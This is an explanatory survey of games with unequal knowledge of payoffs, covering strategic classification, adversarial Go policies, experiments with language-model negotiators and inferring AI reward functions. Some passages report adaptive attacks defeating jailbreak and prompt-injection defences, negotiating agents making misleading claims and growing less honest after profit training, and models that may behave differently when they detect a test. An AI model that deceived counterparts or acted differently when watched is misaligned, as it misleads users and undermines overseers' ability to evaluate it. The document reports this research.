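A rough but plausible guess at an opponent's payoffs may therefore be better than assuming the worst. The evidence is limited, however, because the test messages came from archives. Their senders had adapted to the filters of the time and could not respond to the ones in the experiment.

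*Gradient Methods for Solving Stackelberg Games* (Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2019) made such games easier to solve for models with many parameters, but it still assumes that the defender knows the attacker's payoffs.

Other researchers replaced the known payoffs with probabilities. In *Bayesian Games for Adversarial Regression Problems* (Großhans, Sawade and colleagues, 2013), the defender has a probability distribution over the attacker's possible goals. Rios Insua and colleagues use a related method called adversarial risk analysis, which works as follows when the attacker can see the defence:

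1. The defender describes its uncertainty about the attacker's payoffs and beliefs as a probability distribution.
2. It draws one set of payoffs and beliefs from this distribution and works out which attack would then be best against a given defence.
3. It repeats this many times. The share of draws in which an attack comes out best is the forecast probability of that attack.
4. It does the same for other defences and chooses the one with the highest average payoff.

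If d is the defence, a is an attack and Ψ(x, d) is the attacker's expected payoff from attack x under a random draw, the forecast is

$$p(a\mid d)=P\Big(a=\arg\max_x \Psi(x,d)\Big)$$

For example, suppose the bank's threshold is 6.5 and an applicant's true score is 5.8. The applicant has to add 0.7 to reach it, which is worthwhile only if c is below about 1.43. If the bank considers every cost between 1 and 2 equally likely, it forecasts a 43% chance that the applicant will cheat.

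Rios Insua and colleagues consider Harsanyi's assumption of a shared distribution of types unrealistic in security, where attackers hide what they know. In their model, the defender needs only its own beliefs, though its forecasts are only as good as those beliefs. If the attacker can't see the defence, the defender faces the infinite regress of beliefs about beliefs that Harsanyi wanted to avoid. Rios Insua and colleagues stop at the level where the defender has no more information to use.

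Simulating attackers for every decision can be slow. *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks* (Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues, 2020) offers a faster version for large problems, in which the defender simulates the attacks during training.

A defender who is unsure what the attacker wants may benefit from an attack. *Adversarial Robustness of Similarity-Based Link Prediction* (Zhou, Michalak and Vorobeychik, 2019) considers an analyst trying to work out who is connected to whom in a criminal network. The criminals want to hide a particular connection and can suppress some of the evidence. They know everything about the network and the analyst's plans, while the analyst has only a probability distribution over which connection they want to hide.

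The analyst can protect a few pieces of evidence from tampering, for example by checking them with several witnesses. In experiments, choosing well which pieces to protect greatly reduced the harm from tampering. Protecting more evidence at random sometimes made the analyst's predictions worse. Tampering sometimes improved the predictions, because the criminals cared only about their own connection and the analyst was also trying to predict others.

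*Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning based Topology-Agnostic Defense for Virtual Power Plants* (2026) applies the Bayesian approach to systems that coordinate many small energy sources. The defender starts with probabilities for different types of attacker and updates them from what its detector finds. Updating could make the defender's estimates more accurate, but it also gives attackers a reason to imitate another type, as in the earlier security games.

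### Applicants who don't know the rule

So far the applicants have known the bank's threshold. Many organizations keep their rules secret to prevent gaming, but applicants can still guess them from who has succeeded before. Secrecy can then make the defender's decisions worse.

Suppose again that c is 2, the threshold is 6.5 and there are 100 applicants for each point of score. All applicants share the same estimate of the threshold and raise their scores to exactly that estimate if doing so is worthwhile.

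| Applicants' estimate | Deserving applicants who fail | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 6.50 | None | 0 |
| 6.51 | Those with true scores from 6 to 6.01 | 1 |
| 6.49 | Those with true scores from 6 to 6.5 | 50 |

If the estimate is slightly too high, a few people wrongly decide not to try, but if it is slightly too low, everyone who needed a higher score falls just short. Applicants could avoid most of this by aiming a little above their estimate.

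*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) defines the "price of opacity" as the increase in the defender's error rate when it hides its rule. The paper measures this with data on about 20,000 loan requests from the lending platform Prosper. Simulated applicants saw the results of some other requests, estimated the rule and changed their applications to match. When they had seen few results, hiding the rule raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points compared with publishing it. After they had seen 4,096 results, the increase was still about 4 points.

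Secrecy also hurt qualified applicants. When applicants had seen few results, about half of the qualified people who would have succeeded under a published rule failed under the secret one. Applicants who knew few other borrowers had less to learn from, so they were more likely to be refused by mistake.

This happens because the bank sets its threshold expecting applicants to respond to the real rule. When it hides the rule, it can no longer predict their response. Ghalme and colleagues show that a defender who knew exactly how applicants would misjudge the rule could account for their mistakes. They also found cases in which secrecy helps because applicants' mistakes happen to cancel the rule's own errors. Real applicants may leave themselves a larger margin than the simulated ones did, which would reduce the price of opacity.

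Secrecy can also hurt the defender while it is still improving its rule. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025), applicants don't see the current rule and respond to a weighted average of past ones, much as students look at previous years' admission cutoffs. Each step back in time multiplies a rule's weight by γ, a number between 0 and 1. In the worst case, hiding the rule multiplies the defender's mistakes by about 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9, or by a factor that depends on how many different applicants can make themselves look the same.

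This result covers decision-makers who don't randomize, and it assumes that some rule would sort everyone correctly. If the decision-maker used that rule from the start, applicants' knowledge of past rules would be accurate and the decision-maker would make no mistakes. The extra mistakes happen because applicants respond to rules the decision-maker has already replaced.

A defender can also publish part of its rule. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026) studies systems that must disclose some information but can choose what to leave out. The system chooses its rule and its incomplete description together, so that the rule is as accurate as possible once applicants respond to the description. This gives the system an advantage over applicants, which the bank with a public threshold didn't have.

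### When knowing the policy matters more than knowing the payoffs

Go is a zero-sum game, so neither player can have an advantage in knowing the other's payoffs. A player can still gain a lot from learning its opponent's policy, the rule the opponent uses to choose its moves.

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) took programs that had learned simulated physical contests, such as running past an opponent, and trained new programs to beat them while the original programs stayed fixed. The new programs often won by behaving in unusual ways that caused their opponents to make mistakes, without becoming good at the contest in any ordinary sense. The original programs did better when the researchers hid the new programs' movements from them.

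*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes an adversary that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human. The adversary itself lost to human amateurs. It had gray-box access, meaning it could see how KataGo's network evaluated any position but didn't have the network's weights. Human experts could later learn the strategy and beat Go programs without a computer's help.

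This doesn't contradict the minimax theorem, because KataGo doesn't play a true maximin strategy. It learned mainly by playing against itself, which made it extremely strong in the positions those games produce but didn't protect it against every opponent. Its developers already knew an opponent's payoffs exactly, so they could not have gained anything by studying them further. They would have needed to find the weaknesses in KataGo's policy before an opponent did.

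Defending against such opponents is difficult even when the weakness is known. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences: training programs on positions from the known attack, alternating between training attackers and defenders, and changing the type of neural network. Some defences worked against the old attacks, but new adversaries trained against the defended programs beat all three. Most of the successful new strategies were variants of the original attack, so the programs had learned to resist particular examples but still had the underlying weakness.

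Developers of language models face a similar problem when they add defences to stop people from getting a model to produce forbidden content, or from controlling it through instructions hidden in documents it reads. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 such defences with attacks adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

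Many of the original evaluations had used fixed attacks, designed without regard to the new defence. In game-theoretic terms, they measured how well a leader (the defender) does against a follower (the attacker) who doesn't respond to the leader's commitment. The results are a poor guide to how the defender will do once attackers have studied the defence, even if the defender keeps the details secret, because attackers can learn from repeated attempts.

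The adaptive tests measured whether determined attackers could succeed, not whether the attempt would be worthwhile for them. A real attacker might give up if each attempt costs money or risks losing an account. So a defence that attackers can eventually defeat may still be useful if defeating it would cost them more than they would gain. To judge this, the defender needs to estimate the attacker's gains and costs, just as the bank needed to know c.

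## What AI negotiators do with knowledge of the other side

Companies have begun to let language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, haggle for them. Walmart uses these models to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers, according to *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026). Haggling is a convenient test of whether a model can use knowledge of an opponent's payoffs, because in a simple sale those payoffs depend on one number, the reservation price. This is the most a buyer would pay or the least a seller would accept.

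*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) gives the example of a bag of rice worth $2 to the buyer and $1 to the seller. Any price in between leaves both better off, and the $1 difference is the surplus they divide. If both know both values, the standard prediction is an even split at $1.50. If only the seller knows both, it can hold out for nearly $2, because the buyer can't tell whether the seller is bluffing or really values the rice at close to $2. The informed side should therefore take most of the surplus.

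This prediction is most reliable when the informed side makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. A player that can only accept or reject such an offer gains nothing from knowing the other side's limit, because it only has to compare the offer with its own limit.

### Doing better without knowing

Miceli-Barone and colleagues had pairs of identical models haggle over ten cheap goods, such as rice, soap and canned tuna. In each of up to six rounds, the buyer and seller named their prices at the same time and sent each other a message. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. A profitable deal was always possible because the buyer's limit was above the seller's. An agent that wasn't given the other's limit was given the range it came from.

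Each of five models played 80 negotiations in each of four conditions: both sides knew the other's limit, only the seller did, only the buyer did, or neither did. Nearly all ended in a deal. The table shows how much of the surplus each side got when it knew the other's limit and when it didn't. In both cases, the other side didn't know that side's limit.

| Model | Informed seller | Uninformed seller | Informed buyer | Uninformed buyer |
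|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29% | 47% | 32% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28% | 46% | 35% | 52% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 51% | 37% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41% | 56% | 33% | 44% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 60% | 35% | 40% |

The informed side got less than half of the surplus with every model. Sellers got 15 to 19 percentage points less when they knew the buyer's limit than when they didn't, and buyers got 6 to 21 points less when they knew the seller's.

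The uninformed agents' instructions did not mention that the other side knew their limit. These losses therefore have a different cause from the seller's loss in the earlier shop example, which happened because the buyer expected the seller to be informed.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues think the informed side gave too much ground to the other's extreme opening price. Roughly the same pattern would appear if each side opened with the most extreme price the other might accept, given what it knows, and the two then met halfway. For rice, the seller's limit was between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's was between $2.10 and $3.00. The table assumes the actual limits were the midpoints of these ranges, $1.65 and $2.55.

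| Who knows the other's limit | Seller opens at | Buyer opens at | Halfway price | Seller's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | $2.55 | $1.65 | $2.10 | 50% |
| Only the seller | $2.55 | $1.20 | $1.88 | 25% |
| Only the buyer | $3.00 | $1.65 | $2.33 | 75% |
| Neither | $3.00 | $1.20 | $2.10 | 50% |

An agent that knows the other side's limit opens with a more moderate price, so it gets a worse deal when the two sides meet halfway. In one negotiation, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 buyer knew the seller would accept $3.03 for a six-pack of water but opened at $3.50. The seller didn't know the buyer would pay up to $4.88, and opened at $4.75. They settled on $4.10, which gave the seller 58% of the surplus.

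The rule fits the two Claude models best. GPT-5.5 and Qwen sellers did better than the rule predicts when neither side knew the other's limit. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) found a related pattern in four earlier models. They stuck to extreme prices regardless of how strong their bargaining position was, while people adapted to theirs.

The informed agents also tried to mislead, but this did not get them a good price. GPT-5.2, as a judge that could see both limits, rated the agents' honesty about their own limits from 0 to 4. Their average scores were between 1.0 and 1.3, where 1 means making misleading claims without strictly lying.

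The printed instructions never told the agents to maximize their profit, and those for the rice seller described its aim as "a modest profit". Some agents may therefore have done badly because they weren't trying to get the best price.

### A reversed definition

The paper is inconsistent about which side was informed. Its method section defines "buyer-unaware" to mean that the *buyer* knows both limits, but its results section uses the term to mean that the *seller* does. If the method section were right, the main finding would be reversed, and the informed side would have taken up to 70% of the surplus, much as theory predicts.

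The rest of the paper supports the results section. In the instructions printed for the buyer-unaware condition, the seller gets the buyer's exact limit and the buyer gets only a range. The judge's instructions match this, and the table of honesty scores lists the seller as the informed side. The definition in the method section is therefore most likely a wording error, and the main finding stands. The only remaining doubt is whether the experiment's code labelled the results the same way as the printed instructions.

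The paper also attributes the prices to credulous uninformed agents making concessions that moved the price against them, but its figures show the price moving in those agents' favour.

### A ranked list of priorities

When price is the only term of a sale, one side's gain is the other's loss. With several terms, an agent that knows what the other side cares about can concede terms that matter little to itself and ask for something valuable in return. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, tested this using a car sale with ten terms, including the price, model, delivery date and warranty.

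Each agent had private weights for how much each term mattered to it. An informed agent also saw which terms were critical, important or flexible for the other agent, and which direction the other wanted each term to move. Its instructions included advice on using this list to its own benefit. The table shows average results from 100 negotiations per condition between two copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. An agent scores 0 if the deal is no better for it than walking away and 1 if the deal is ideal.

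| Who saw the other's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | Negotiations without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Only the buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Only the seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Giving the list to the seller helped the buyer. The seller's own score fell by 0.044, less than twice the standard error of the difference, so there is only weak evidence that the list hurt the seller, and no sign that it helped. The result was similar with another model, DeepSeek-R1. When only the seller had the list, the buyer gained 0.070 and the seller lost 0.016.

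The agents had understood the list. By the middle of the negotiation, more than 70% of informed buyers' beliefs about what the other side wanted were correct. Cosentino and colleagues used a language model to extract these beliefs from each agent's written reasoning. They counted a belief as correct if it named one of the other side's five most important terms and the right direction.

To find out what went wrong, Cosentino and colleagues compared each agent's successive offers using two measures, the concession c and the agent's own gain g:

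$$c=\sum_{f}\max(0,\,d_f\,\Delta_f)\qquad\qquad g=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\operatorname{sign}(\theta_k)\,\Delta_k$$

The concession is measured over the terms that the agent mentions when reasoning about what the other side wants. Δ_f is the change in the agent's offer on term f, on a scale from 0 to 1, and d_f is +1 if the agent thinks the other side wants more of that term and −1 if it thinks the other side wants less. The agent's own gain is an average over its K most important terms. The sign of the agent's weight θ_k on each term gives the direction it prefers, and moves in that direction count as positive.

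Suppose a seller's three most important terms are the price, the delivery date and the trade-in value of the buyer's old car. The seller believes the buyer wants a lower price and cuts its price by 0.1, so its concession is 0.1. If it changes nothing else, its own gain is −0.1/3, or about −0.03. If it also lowers the trade-in value by 0.3, its own gain is (0.3 − 0.1)/3, or about 0.07.

A good negotiator would pair concessions with gains of its own. In the experiment, when an agent made a concession, its own gain was typically near zero or negative, and the gain was lowest for the side that had the list. Sellers often gave buyers the model or interior they preferred without getting a noticeably higher price. The final price depended much more on the first price either agent proposed than on how much the price mattered to them.

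A negative own gain isn't always a mistake. An agent that opens with ambitious demands has to concede later, and the measure doesn't account for concessions that the other side repays in its next offer. Informed agents did worse on this measure than uninformed ones, and that comparison is therefore more informative than the negative values.

Cosentino and colleagues also tried requiring both agents to write down, before each offer, what they would give up and what they would ask for in return. This did not make the deals more efficient, and the share of negotiations that ended without a deal rose from 13% to 20%.

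The agents in this experiment had a list of the terms that mattered to the other side, but it didn't show how much of one term the other side would trade for another, or the worst deal it would accept. The agents were advised to offer just enough for the other side to accept, but they couldn't work out from the list how much that was. The results therefore don't show what the models would have done with the other side's full payoffs.

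### Exact values and final offers

Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) compared rankings with exact values in *Who Should Know What?*. They tested ten models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, which are newer than those in the other experiments. They told every agent to seek only its own gain.

In one game, two copies of a model traded goods after each had seen either a ranking of the other's preferences or the other's exact values. In some markets, the second agent had more room to gain at the first agent's expense. In those markets, GPT-6 Sol's second agent gained 11 percentage points of the maximum total when both agents saw exact values instead of rankings, while the first lost 22.5. Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 showed the same pattern, but with Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.3, exact values helped both agents. Some recent models can therefore use exact payoffs to take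 more for themselves, although both sides had the information in this game.

Erdogan and colleagues also tested one-sided knowledge in haggling over a single item. They told one agent both sides' limits, and the other agent didn't know they had. In the shortest version, one agent made an offer and the other could only accept or reject it.

- When the seller made the offer, knowing the buyer's limit increased the seller's gains with all ten models.
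- When the buyer made the offer, the seller's knowledge left its gains unchanged or lower with nine of the ten.

This is close to what theory predicts. However, Erdogan and colleagues compared these results with a condition in which both agents knew that a profitable deal was possible. The uninformed agent in the one-sided condition didn't know this, which may explain part of the change.

Results varied more between models in longer negotiations. When both agents knew both limits and the seller made the only offer, GPT-5.1 sellers took 97% of the surplus in the deals they reached. When the agents could exchange six messages, the sellers' share fell to 75%. Grok 4.7 sellers who made the first offer still took 99% after six messages. The informed agents' poor results in Miceli-Barone and colleagues' six-round negotiations may therefore reflect how those models haggled more than whether language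 models can use an opponent's limit.

One-sided knowledge also helped in auctions where three buyers and three sellers submitted prices at the same time. Here everyone knew which side had the exact values. The informed side's share of the gains rose with all four models that Erdogan and colleagues tested.

Giving both sides exact values often reduced the gains from trade instead. Sellers asked for more and buyers generally offered less, so many profitable trades failed. Claude Opus 5.5's markets achieved 64% of the possible gains when agents saw exact values and 95% when they saw only rankings. A market designer who wants as many profitable trades as possible may therefore do better to give such agents only rankings.

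Cosentino and colleagues cite an older experiment, from *LLMs at the Bargaining Table* (Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2024), as evidence that models can exploit one-sided knowledge of a price limit. Two copies of Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, both told to be strategic, aggressive and completely rational, haggled with each other, and the seller made the first offer. When both agents knew both limits, moving first gave the seller an advantage. When only the buyer knew the seller's limit, this advantage shrank considerably, unless the two limits were far apart.

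The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the seller also had no strong advantage when neither agent knew the other's limit. The seller may have lost its advantage because it no longer knew the buyer's limit, rather than because the buyer made good use of knowing the seller's.

### Private information in supply contracts

Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations in which two agents, a buyer for a shop and its supplier, negotiated a quantity of goods and a total payment. Both knew that each unit cost the supplier 30 and would sell for 60, but only the buyer knew whether average demand would be 80 units or 40. The buyer therefore knew both sides' payoffs, while the supplier knew only its own and the odds of each level of demand. A buyer with high demand can gain by making the supplier believe demand is low.

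Nine models from three companies took part. When both agents were the same model, the informed buyer's average share of the surplus was 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's. Knowing more therefore didn't guarantee the buyer more than half. In every negotiation, only the buyer knew demand, so the experiment can't show how much that knowledge added to its share.

Liang and Xu also varied how much each agent would lose from delay under its instructions. This had by far the largest effect of any factor they varied on how the agents divided the surplus. A company using such an agent could therefore gain more by changing the agent's instructions than by learning more about its opponent.

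More capable models did better in some ways. The companies' best models achieved 99% of the possible surplus, compared with 91% for the weakest. The weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19% of negotiations, while the middle group did so in 0.6% and the best models never did. AI negotiators are unlikely to keep making such mistakes. The earlier finding in *LLM Rationalis?* that better models did not negotiate better may already be out of date.

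When models from different companies negotiated with each other, capability did not determine which one got the larger share of the surplus. As sellers, Alibaba's best model kept 27% and Google's kept 48%.

Project Deal, a small marketplace trial, had suggested a simpler pattern. Liang and Xu report that more capable agents in the trial sold for more and bought for less. Erdogan and colleagues describe how about seventy employees of the AI company Anthropic let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings for a week in December 2025. The agents closed 186 deals worth more than $4,000 in total. All of them were versions of Claude, so the trial could not reveal differences between companies. It also didn't test what an agent would gain from knowing the other side's limit.

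### Training for profit

Most of these experiments used general-purpose models not trained to bargain. Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that earns a higher reward. The reward was the model's share of the surplus, or zero if there was no deal. During training, the model knew its opponent's limit, but the opponent, an untrained copy of the same model, didn't know the trained model's limit.

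The table shows how results in this condition changed after training with two algorithms, GRPO and CISPO. Prices and payoffs are fractions of the surplus, and honesty is on the judge's scale from 0 to 4.

| Trained agent | Price | Own payoff | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer, GRPO | −0.45 | +0.34 | −0.35 |
| Buyer, CISPO | −0.46 | +0.37 | −0.36 |
| Seller, GRPO | +0.35 | +0.31 | −0.44 |
| Seller, CISPO | +0.47 | +0.18 | −0.72 |

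The CISPO seller went further than theory predicts for an informed player. It raised the average price slightly above the buyer's limit, so untrained buyers, who had previously kept 63% of the surplus, lost money on average. But its deal rate also fell by 28 percentage points.

Trained buyers seem to have learned to use knowledge of the seller's limit. GRPO training lowered the price by 0.45 when only the buyer knew the other side's limit, but by only 0.21 when neither side knew the other's. Trained sellers raised the price at least as much when they didn't know the buyer's limit as when they did, so they may just have learned to ask for more.

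Nothing in the reward encouraged dishonesty, and some of the drop in honesty scores may reflect higher prices rather than more false statements. In one example, the seller's opening message had the same bland talk of a fair price before and after training, but the trained seller asked a higher price, $7.00 for a bag of salt that was worth at most $6.17 to the buyer. The judge gave the trained seller 0 for honesty and the untrained one 2. The size of the drop also depended on details of the training. It was only half as large for the CISPO buyer when Miceli-Barone and colleagues left out a step that replaced rewards with their ranks.

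Training the same model to play both buyer and seller against itself favoured sellers rather than leading to even splits. It also made deals less frequent, so the two sides together got less of the possible surplus than before training.

These results come from one small model that didn't reason in writing before it answered, and a larger model might learn to bargain differently. Guided prompts and further training can also improve models' bargaining, as Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026) found in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*. Judging by the experiments with general-purpose models, a company that accidentally reveals its price limit to an untrained opposing agent might lose little. It could lose nearly the whole surplus to an agent trained for profit.

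## Judging whether a deployed AI system faces the asymmetry

A company that is about to deploy an AI system can't test it against every opponent it will meet. It can still find out whether the system is likely to be on either side of the asymmetry by answering five questions:

1. What are the system's payoffs?
2. How could others learn them?
3. What limits how much they can learn?
4. What does the system know about the payoffs of the people it deals with?
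5. Can the better-informed side turn its knowledge into a gain?

### What counts as the system's payoffs

At least four things could count as an AI system's payoffs: the reward the developer used in training, the rules the developer publishes, the instructions of the operator (the company that builds a service on the model), and the preferences the system shows in its behaviour.

The training reward is a score for the model's outputs, and a deployed model no longer receives it. The model keeps the habits that earned high scores, which may not be the ones the developer wanted. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations.

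The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI calls it "an interface, not an implementation" and usually writes it up to three months ahead of its models' current behaviour. OpenAI wants to benefit humanity, but it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal on their own. They should instead follow instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, in that order of priority. Anyone who mistook OpenAI's mission for the model's payoffs would therefore predict the wrong behaviour.

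The candidates can differ even on a small purchase. Suppose a shopping agent can buy a blender for $40 that arrives in three days, or the same blender from another shop that delivers tomorrow. The developer's published rules require the agent to serve the user but, unlike the other candidates, don't specify how many dollars it is worth to get the blender two days sooner.

| Basis | Value of one day | Most the faster shop could charge |
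|---|---|---|
| Operator's instructions | $3 | $46 |
| Agent's past purchases | $5 | $50 |
| User's own preferences | $1 | $42 |

The faster shop can charge $50, because the agent's behaviour determines whether the sale goes through. The user then pays $8 more than the quick delivery is worth. An assessment therefore needs two sets of payoffs. The preferences shown in the system's behaviour predict what it will do, so an opponent would want to learn them. The payoffs of the user or operator are needed to measure the damage.

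### How others can learn them

The easiest source is the developer's own publications. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, of October 29, 2026, announced a version organized around five values: staying faithful to what people intend, doing as little harm as possible, being honest and open, helping people make their own choices, and acting with care. Some of the document's examples are specific enough to interest an opponent. In one, which Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes, a user asks the model to get a $150 flight-change fee cancelled by any means. The airline makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers. The model may not invent a death in the family and has to report that it failed.

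A seller who expects an agent to follow this rule can ask directly whether the user would pay $80. If the agent says no when the user's limit is lower and declines to answer when it is higher, declining reveals that the limit is above $80. To keep the limit private without lying, the agent has to decline every such question. OpenAI's other guidance supports this, because OpenAI wants its models to leave what users tell them in private out of messages to third parties.

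Anthropic publishes a similar document for its Claude models, Anthropic's *Claude's constitution*, whose primary intended reader is Claude itself.

Downloadable weights reveal much more, because anyone who has them can run a private copy of the model and put it through the same negotiation thousands of times. The learners in earlier sections lost sales or suffered successful attacks as they made their queries, but querying a private copy takes only computing time, and nobody else sees it. This makes some slow methods practical. In an earlier game, a leader had to find one particular half of its 20 actions, out of 184,756 possibilities. At one query a second, that takes just over two days. With 40 actions it would take more than 4,000 years, or about five months with 10,000 copies running at once.

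A model may also serve millions of users as identical copies, so whatever an opponent learns from one copy applies to the rest. Suppose a seller spends $10,000 to find a tactic that gets an extra 50 cents per sale from a shopping agent. The seller needs 20,000 sales to recover the money, which would take 200 years with one household that buys 100 things a year, but far less time across every household that uses the agent. Copies also help the operator, which can compare the prices they pay, notice which seller is doing suspiciously well, and correct every copy at once.

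### Inferring a reward from outputs

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function, a rule that scores each output, that would explain a system's behaviour. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tried it on two small language models that they had trained to avoid toxic language. They added a scoring layer to a model's internal representation of a text and adjusted it until non-toxic sentences scored higher than toxic ones. They then checked the scores on 500 new sentences, half of them toxic.

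Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, compared pairs of outputs for the same prompt, one from the model before training and one from after. They applied the earlier quantal response formula to each pair, with the unknown reward function in place of the follower's payoffs. They calculated how plausible each possible reward function was given the evidence, instead of choosing one, and updated these estimates over five batches of data.

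| Experiment | Model size (parameters) | Aim | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joselowitz and colleagues | 70 million | Avoiding toxicity | 84.2% |
| Joselowitz and colleagues | 410 million | Avoiding toxicity | 88.5% |
| Bou and colleagues | 1 billion | Avoiding toxicity | 75.2% |
| Bou and colleagues | 8 billion | Avoiding toxicity | 77.3% |
| Bou and colleagues | 1 billion | Helpfulness | 72.5% |
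| Bou and colleagues | 8 billion | Helpfulness | 72.9% |

Guessing would be right half the time in every row. The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, because Joselowitz and colleagues classified single sentences and Bou and colleagues ranked pairs. (The abstract of *Insights from the Inverse* gives 85% as the maximum, lower than the 88.5% in its results.)

High accuracy still leaves the payoffs uncertain, because many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Joselowitz and colleagues found eight reward functions for their smaller model that sorted sentences about equally well. Some mainly punished toxic sentences, and others mainly rewarded harmless ones. The difference matters when the model has to take a risk. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for a good answer, 0 for silence and −10 for an insult, while another gives 10, 0 and −1. Both rank the three outcomes in the same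 order, but if an attempted answer has a 20% chance of turning into an insult, a model that maximizes the first stays silent and one that maximizes the second answers.

More data narrows the range of plausible reward functions but may not improve predictions. Bou and colleagues' five-batch method narrowed that range much more than a single round of learning did, but its accuracy on pairs was 75.2%, compared with 76.0% for the single round. *Learning from Failures* (2025) proposes concentrating on pairs that the current estimate gets wrong or predicts with low confidence, which also rules out more reward functions.

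A poor estimate of a reward can do the most damage when someone acts on it. Bou and colleagues trained a new model on the reward they had inferred after one batch, and the model avoided toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". Rewards inferred after later batches didn't cause this. An opponent who plans around an estimated reward could make a similar mistake, because the plan that looks best may be one the estimate overrates.

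These methods are of limited use to an ordinary opponent. Both teams used the models' internal representations and compared behaviour before and after training, which someone who can only chat with a closed model cannot do. Both also chose the aim in advance. Their results show that researchers can confirm a suspected aim in a small open model, which is much easier than discovering an unknown one in a leading model.

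A model's aims are also harder to infer if it can detect that it is being studied. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that behaviour doesn't depend on how the observer collects the data. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, its outputs may fit several aims that would lead to different behaviour in real use. A leader whose follower gives misleading responses faces a similar problem, although a model's outputs can mislead without anyone having planned it.

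Many opponents don't need to know an AI system's reward function. A seller mainly needs to know the buyer's reservation price, and a short series of offers may be enough to find it.

### What limits others' knowledge

The operator's instructions are usually private and may contain the facts an opponent most wants, such as a budget or a minimum price. Developers also keep some guidance private. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* says the company may give Claude supplementary guidelines on matters such as cybersecurity requests. Someone with a private copy of a model can test it with many invented instructions, but still has to guess which ones the operator uses.

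Knowledge of a model also goes out of date. October's version of the Model Spec replaced one that was only ten weeks old, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). If the seller that spent $10,000 makes 200 sales a day to shopping agents, it needs 100 days to recover the money, so a new model after ten weeks would leave it with a loss. But not every revision changes much. Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the order of authority essentially unchanged and the new document similar to the old one in practice. A downloaded model doesn't change unless its operator replaces or retrains it.

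Even an accurate written rule does not specify a payoff. Mowshowitz notes that the five values often conflict, and a list of values doesn't specify how much of one a model would give up for another, which is the kind of figure the blender example needed.

Finally, a model's trained character may not carry over from one setting to another. OpenAI notes that no training process can cover every situation a model meets in real use. A seller who has studied a model's behavior in chat may therefore mispredict its behavior when shopping. The operator can make the same mistake, and unlike the seller, it has promised its users that the agent will behave well. Both would learn more from testing the model on actual purchases than from reading about its character.

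### When the system knows what the user would pay

An AI system can also have this advantage over its user. A system that has a record of a user's purchases, location and worries about money may be able to estimate the most that user would pay. Mondaq's *Surveillance Pricing* describes surveillance pricing as the use of consumer data, algorithms and AI to set individual prices. It differs from dynamic pricing, in which prices depend on demand or the time of day rather than on who is buying.

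Nobody knows how common the practice is. Smalley (2026), in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*, reports widespread suspicion of grocery stores, ride-hailing companies and airlines, but limited public evidence. In 2025 a San Francisco news outlet found that booking sites quoted lower prices for the same New York hotel rooms when its reporter's browser appeared to be in Phoenix. In 2022 Target paid $5 million to settle a lawsuit alleging that it showed customers lower prices in the parking lot than in the store. Both cases involved pricing by location, which a company can do without estimating anyone's personal limit.

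A whistleblower's account comes closer. According to the New York City Council, the whistleblower revealed that a major ride-hailing company charged passengers more when their phone batteries were low, since they might have no other way home. If so, the company was using a sign of desperation to estimate what a passenger would pay. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission ordered nine companies, including Uber, DoorDash and Walmart, to answer questions about how they use personal data to set prices and pay. Their answers may provide better evidence.

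Lawmakers have acted without waiting for it. The table combines Smalley's report with PYMNTS's *New Jersey Bans Surveillance Pricing and Freezes Digital Shelf Labels* (2026), National Law Review's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire* and Mondaq's *The Price Isn’t Right*.

| Place | Main provision | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Maryland | Food retailers and delivery services may not set prices using personal data | Passed in April 2026 |
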